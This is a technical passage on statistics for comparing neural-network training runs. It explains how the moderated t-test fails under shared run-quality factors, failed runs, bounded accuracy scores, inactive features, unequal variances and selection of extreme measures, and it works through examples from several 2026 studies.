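The moderated t-test assumes independent runs, normal scores, equal variances in both arms and many separate measures. Trained networks can violate all of these conditions. Some violations only make the test too cautious, but others produce false findings on hundreds of measures at once.

### Measures that share the same runs

When ten thousand features are scored in the same six runs, their variance estimates are not independent. If one run trains unusually well, many of its scores rise together, and the variance estimates for those features all err in the same direction.

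In the extreme case, a single number q describes the quality of each run, and every score is

score = μ + c × q,

where μ and c are fixed for each measure. Dividing the scores by c gives every measure the same variance estimate, which is the variance of q between runs. The log variances then have no spread at all, so Smyth's formulas give an infinite d0. With 1,000 measures and two arms of three runs, limma's cap allows 4,000 degrees of freedom, and the t threshold for p = 0.05 falls to 1.96. But the 1,000 estimates are copies of one estimate with four degrees of freedom, and a t with four degrees of freedom exceeds 1.96 in 12% of experiments.

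Every measure has the same t, so an experiment produces either no false findings or 1,000 of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't help, because it declares every measure significant when all the p-values are below the target false discovery rate. A Bonferroni correction lowers the chance of any false finding to 1.5%. Ordinary t-tests keep the error rate at 5%, but their false positives also occur all at once.

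Partial correlation has the same effect, but milder. If two measures have normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, their variance estimates have correlation ρ². Shared sampling error moves all the log variances together, so it doesn't add to their spread. Smyth's formulas still subtract the full amount expected for independent measures, which makes d0 too high. The prior variance is also less certain than it would be with the same number of independent measures, because an average of equally correlated variance estimates has at most d/ρ² degrees of freedom, however many are averaged.

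The table shows both effects for two arms of three runs each, with a true d0 of 6 and a very large number of measures. The d0 values correspond to the average spread of the log variances over many experiments.

| Correlation between any two measures | Estimated d0 | Degrees of freedom behind the average variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 67 | 6 |
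| 0.9 | infinite | 5 |

Correlations up to about 0.5 do limited damage. Above that, the estimate of d0 quickly becomes meaningless.

Correlation that affects only neighbouring measures matters less. In *On F-Modelling Based Empirical Bayes Estimation of Variances*, Kwon and Zhao (2018) simulated several patterns of correlated measures but estimated the variances as if the measures were independent. Intervals from their shrinkage method still had close to the intended coverage. This was also mostly true with correlations taken from real gene data. In their strongest artificial pattern, the correlation was 0.99 between adjacent measures and decayed with distance, so 3,000 measures gave about as much information on the average variance as 30 independent ones. None of the artificial patterns had a factor that affected every measure, which is the main risk with training runs.

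A few runs can also fail to reveal that such a factor exists. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied language models that answer questions from a store of notes and add each answer to the store. The seed chose the invented fact that the notes were about, so this was not a study of retraining. But five models shared each seed, much as many measures share each run. With three seeds, the seed appeared to explain 2.0% of the variance in outcomes. With nine, it explained 68.8%. For m models and n seeds, with correlation ρ between results on the same seed, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise overall average is

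nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here, 45 runs therefore carry only as much information as 12 independent runs. Comparisons of two treatments on the same seeds lost far less information, because most of the seed's effect cancelled. This makes the estimated difference between treatments more precise, but it doesn't make the variance estimates of different measures independent.

To look for a shared factor, an analyst can subtract each arm's mean from its scores, divide each measure by its standard deviation, and run a principal component analysis. With two arms of three runs each, the residuals have only four dimensions. If thousands of measures were unrelated, each component would hold about 25% of the variance. If every pair of measures had a correlation of 0.5, the first component would typically hold about 60%.

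One remedy is to cap the degrees of freedom at d/ρ², where ρ² is the average squared correlation between measures, instead of at the sum over measures. Ideally, ρ² comes from an earlier experiment with more runs, because with only four degrees of freedom, even unrelated measures have an average squared correlation of 0.25. Another remedy is to subtract each run's average score and test whether a benchmark changed more than the rest, but this would also remove a real improvement that affected all benchmarks equally.

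### Runs that fail

Normally distributed scores cluster around one value, but scores from training runs sometimes form separate clusters. Suppose one run in five fails and scores about 40, while the others score about 70 and differ by roughly a point. The true standard deviation is 12 points. In a sample of three runs, all succeed 51% of the time (0.8³), and the estimated standard deviation is then about 1 point.

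The true difference in means between this method and one that always scores about 70 is 6 points. In the 51% of experiments without a failure, the 95% interval is roughly −2.3 to 2.3, which excludes 6. The interval therefore misses the true difference in about half of all experiments, instead of 5%.

Shrinkage can't correct this if a failed run does badly on every measure. When all the runs succeed, the variances of the other measures are too small as well, and so is the prior variance estimated from them. Shrinkage can also do harm when some runs fail. If both arms have the same 20% failure rate, about one experiment in ten has two failures in one arm and none in the other, which gives a t of about 2 on every measure. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.12, but it falls just below 0.05 if the matching variances across measures have made d0 infinite.

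If runs instead fail independently on different measures, the other measures help. With six runs, 74% of measures would have at least one failure, so the prior would reflect how variable scores can be. But the prior's true shape would have two peaks, which requires a flexible prior.

When outcomes are split like this, results from three seeds can be very misleading, as the note-writing study shows. Each store began with nine false notes out of ten and nearly always ended either mostly true or almost entirely false. Of 220 runs, 3.6% finished in the range between those outcomes, whereas an even spread of final values would have put 20.6% there. In one setting with fewer false notes at the start, the average final share of false notes over 20 runs was 0.46, but no run finished between 0.31 and 0.51.

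With three seeds, the five models ended with mostly false notes in 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 of their three runs. With 44 seeds, their rates were 68%, 71%, 73%, 82% and 100%, and the model that had scored 0 out of 3 had the 68% rate. If the original 15 runs had been independent, the chance of seven or fewer such outcomes would have been about 0.7%. But the models shared seeds, so the 15 runs were equivalent to only about four independent runs, which makes the result much less surprising. The rank correlation between how often models copied false notes early on and their final outcomes also weakened, from up to 0.98 at three seeds to between 0.31 and 0.80 at 44. Chen and colleagues found that the better estimates did not change their verdicts on four interventions.

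Failures also occur in ordinary training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, trained language models with up to 3.1 billion parameters, usually with three seeds per arm. In one arm, one run diverged about two thirds of the way through training, and the published mean covers only the other two. The omission matters little in this case, because the two remaining runs were already clearly worse than the reference. But two runs leave only one degree of freedom for estimating variance, and their mean describes the method only in runs where training succeeds.

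The same study trained image generators, some without a stabilising step called query–key normalisation. In each of two arms, one of the three runs diverged in the last 3% of training, after its gradients had been normal, so measuring noise between earlier checkpoints would not have replaced running more seeds. Both failures were on seed 44, which suggests that failures may be related across arms, although two independent failures would fall on the same one of three seeds a third of the time.

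Hu and colleagues report that one family of designs never diverged in six runs without the normalisation. Even if a third of all runs failed, six in a row would succeed 9% of the time. The stronger evidence that these designs are stable is that they limit the size of the weights involved. With the normalisation, none of 41 runs diverged.

With three runs, a failure usually appears as two close scores and one distant one, as in the Greek-reasoning experiment. A method's success rate is harder to judge from so few runs. Three successes out of three are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%. A method that fails one time in five needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

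A reasonable approach is to report the failure rate separately, then apply the moderated t-test to the scores of successful runs. Researchers should define failure from the training log, not the scores. Hu and colleagues, for example, counted an image-generator run as diverged if its gradients repeatedly exceeded a set limit after the first 20,000 steps. Fixing the list of seeds in advance also prevents researchers from quietly replacing a bad seed. Reveron-Fonseca fixed all 30 seeds before the first run. Software faults are different from training failures. Sengupta excluded runs affected by two numerical errors, but only after finding and repairing the causes.

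With few seeds, splitting the analysis leaves little power to detect a difference in failure rates. If all three runs of one method fail and all three of the other succeed, an exact test still gives a two-sided p of 0.10. Comparing only the successful runs also ignores how often each method works.

### Scores near a floor or a ceiling

A normal distribution has no limits and can have any variance, whatever its mean. Accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, and its variance usually depends on where in that range it is. If a network answers n questions independently, each with probability p of being right, its accuracy has a standard deviation of

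√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 questions, the binomial standard error is 1.6 points at 50% accuracy and 0.7 points at 95%, so the variances differ fivefold. A single prior variance would be too low for a benchmark at 50% and too high for one at 95%. A method that raised accuracy from 50% to 95% would also have a lower variance than the method it replaced.

*Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, uses this formula to separate the noise of a finite test from other variation between seeds:

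SD(residual) = √(SD(observed)² − SD(binomial)²).

The binomial formula works if every seed gets a fresh sample of independent questions. If all runs answer the same questions, it can overestimate the between-seed variance. For example, if every run gets the same half of the questions right, every run scores 50% and the variance is zero. Differences in run quality push the variance above the binomial value, because a better run does better on many questions at once. The formula is therefore a useful comparison, but not a lower limit for the between-seed variance.

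A common remedy is to transform accuracies before testing. The *logit* of an accuracy is log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. However, it overcorrects for binomial noise. The standard deviation of the logit is approximately

1/√(np(1 − p)),

or 0.063 at 50% and 0.145 at 95%. The variances still differ fivefold, but now the 95% benchmark is the noisier one. The arcsine of √p is better suited to this kind of noise, because its standard deviation is close to 1/(2√n) at any accuracy that isn't extreme. The logit is suitable when differences between runs come mainly from a quality factor that moves every question's log odds by a similar amount. If that factor has a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy varies by 2.5 points near 50% and by 0.5 points near 95%.

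An analyst with an earlier set of repeated runs can plot each measure's variance against its mean on all three scales and choose the scale where the variance changes least with the mean. Choosing the scale that gives the smallest p-values in the current experiment would invalidate the test.

Transforming also changes which differences count as large. On the logit scale, an improvement from 95% to 96% is larger than one from 50% to 55% (0.23 against 0.20). Perfect scores have an infinite logit, so the analyst has to adjust them, for example by adding 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers. Fitting a trend, as limma-trend does, keeps the original units but needs enough measures to estimate the trend.

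Neither remedy works if something other than the mean score determines the variance. Hu and colleagues trained language models on C4, a collection of web text, and measured their loss on other collections. The table shows one arm with three seeds.

| Text collection | Mean loss | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 2.462 | 0.0016 |
| DCLM (web text) | 3.007 | 0.0094 |
| OLM-Wiki (encyclopedia) | 3.125 | 0.0261 |
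| StarCoder (code) | 3.032 | 0.0782 |
| ProofPile (mathematics) | 3.859 | 0.0743 |
| OLM-arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.745 | 0.0999 |

DCLM and StarCoder have almost the same mean loss, but StarCoder's range is eight times as wide, probably because C4's developers removed every page containing a curly bracket, so the models saw little code or LaTeX in training. Modeling spread as a function of mean loss would miss this difference. Separate priors for familiar and unfamiliar text would fit better, but an analyst would need far more than three collections of each kind to estimate them.

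### Features that never vary

Some features are inactive in every run, so their scores and estimated variances are all zero. Smyth's formulas for d0 use log variances, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single such feature makes the formulas fail.

Replacing each zero with a tiny positive number lets the calculation finish but can badly distort the result. Suppose the other features follow a prior with d0 = 6, and the replacement is one hundred-thousandth of the median variance. The estimate of d0 falls to about 2 if 1% of features are inactive, and to about 0.8 if 5% are, at which point shrinkage almost disappears. The result depends largely on the arbitrary replacement value. The robust version of the moderated test limits this distortion when fewer than 5% of features are inactive, because it resets the lowest 5% of variances.

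It is better to remove these features before estimating the prior. The removal rule should use activity over all runs combined, such as a minimum number of text positions at which a feature is active, and ignore which arm each run belongs to. A rule requiring activity in both arms would remove features that one training method had eliminated, which may be the most interesting ones. The analyst can list those features separately with the number of runs in which each was active.

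Rounding can also produce zero variances. Scores on a 30-question test move in steps of 3.3 points, so three runs can easily get identical scores even when their underlying abilities differ. In this case the measure should stay in the analysis, but its variance needs a minimum based on the step size.

### Variance that depends on the method and the amount of data

The usual moderated t-test pools both arms into one variance estimate per measure. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, show how badly a pooled estimate can fit. They trained networks to predict numerical values and the uncertainty of each prediction, using six data sets, nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples, and 50 repetitions of each combination. Each repetition drew a new training set, so the results include variation from the data as well as from the seed.

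For two methods, the variance between runs usually shrank steadily as the training set grew. For two others, which train the network to output its own uncertainty, the variance peaked at intermediate sizes on three of the real data sets. On robot arm data, the peak was at 500 examples with 20, 30 or 50 repetitions. Changing the training objective greatly reduced the irregular behaviour. A prior variance estimated for one method or training size may therefore be wrong for another, and more training data does not guarantee more stable scores.

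The worst case was a data set on bicycle rentals in Seoul, where the typical error of a single run was 93.6% of the average score and only 5.9% of runs came within 10% of that average. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread, about 8.5% would have. The scores are probably skewed, with a few very bad runs pulling the average away from the rest, so unequal variance and non-normal scores occur together.

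AI agents can show the same imbalance without retraining. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that looked up memories by similarity of meaning varied more between seeds than those with any other memory system. In the worst case, their success rates over three seeds were 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75.

But equal variance is sometimes a good assumption. Hu and colleagues published the C4 loss for each seed in nine arms of their smallest model, covering three designs and three lengths of training. The standard deviations range from 0.0004 to 0.0014, but with three runs per arm, chance could easily produce that range. Pooling all nine arms gives a standard deviation of 0.0009 with 18 degrees of freedom. For the smallest difference between designs at the shortest training length, the published interval, paired by seed, is −0.0049 to 0.0065. An interval that used the pooled estimate and treated the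 runs as independent would be −0.0008 to 0.0024, less than a third as wide. Nine groups of three are too few to rule out moderate differences in variance, but these arms differ only in training length and one restriction on the weights, so similar variances are plausible.

Equal numbers of runs reduce the error from unequal variances but do not eliminate it. If all the variation is in one of two arms with three runs each, the ordinary t-test has a false positive rate of 11% at the 5% level, because its variance estimate has two degrees of freedom instead of the four the test assumes. Shrinkage helps only slightly. Smyth's formulas also assume four degrees of freedom, so they attribute the extra scatter in the variance estimates to real differences between measures. For many independent measures with identical true variances, they give d0 = 2.9 instead of infinity, and the false positive rate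 is about 9%.

To check for this problem, the analyst can calculate log(sA²/sB²) for every measure, where sA² and sB² are the two arms' variances. If the true variances are equal and the arms have the same number of runs, these values should average close to zero. If they don't, the unequal-variance methods are more suitable. But all the measures come from the same six runs, so one bad run can shift the average. A consistent imbalance across measures is a reason to train more runs before concluding that one method is inherently less stable.

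### Measures selected because they look extreme

Researchers usually report only the few of the 10,000 features with the largest differences or the smallest p-values, and this selection weakens the guarantees of shrinkage. With the correct prior, a Bayesian estimate remains valid after selection, because it already conditions on the data used to select. In practice the prior is itself an estimate, and it fits typical measures better than the unusual ones that selection favours.

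Suppose a prior with d0 = 6 and s0 = 0.5 fits 95% of null measures, and the remaining 5% have a true standard deviation of 2. At p < 0.001, the moderated test gives false positives for about 2.6% of the noisy measures, 26 times the stated rate. More than half of all false positives come from the noisy 5%, and a short list of top results would contain mostly the measures the prior fits worst.

Kwon and Zhao tested the effect of selection by simulating 3,000 measures with three degrees of freedom each, choosing the one with the largest ordinary t, and calculating a 95% interval for its true value. In many cases, intervals from two earlier shrinkage methods contained that value as little as 75% of the time. These intervals shrink the estimated value as well as its variance, so the 75% figure does not apply directly to the moderated t-test. A Bonferroni-corrected t interval was reliable but extended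 about 51 estimated standard errors in each direction.

Their own method held close to 95% in most settings, with much shorter intervals. It assumes no particular shape for the prior, and for four degrees of freedom it reduces to a simple formula:

estimated variance = 2 × (H − s²),

where H is the harmonic mean of all the observed variances at least as large as s². The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. For a measure with a tiny s², H covers nearly all measures and the estimate depends mostly on them.

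The formula is unreliable for the noisiest measures, because few others have variances as large. If the two largest variances are 4.0 and 4.1, the formula estimates the smaller one as only 0.1. Kwon and Zhao's convergence proof excludes the extreme upper end for this reason. Their simulations were unlikely to reveal the problem, since a large ordinary t usually comes with a small variance. Ranking measures by new t-statistics calculated from these estimates could put the second-noisiest measure first.

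Selected differences also remain exaggerated after the variances are shrunk, as with measure B in the worked example. If none of 500 independent measures truly differed, the ordinary 95% interval for the measure with the largest t would almost never contain zero, even if every variance were known exactly.

The most direct remedy is to select measures with one set of runs and estimate their differences with another. Kwon and Zhao did something similar when they randomly split each of two real data sets and counted how many findings from the first part failed to appear in the second. Their method had the fewest such failures. With training seeds, the second set must consist of separately trained networks. An analyst with six runs per arm could use three for selection and three for estimation, but the first step would then miss more real differences. If the second step covers only a few measures,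 the analyst can use ordinary t-tests, corrected for that number of measures, without a variance prior.
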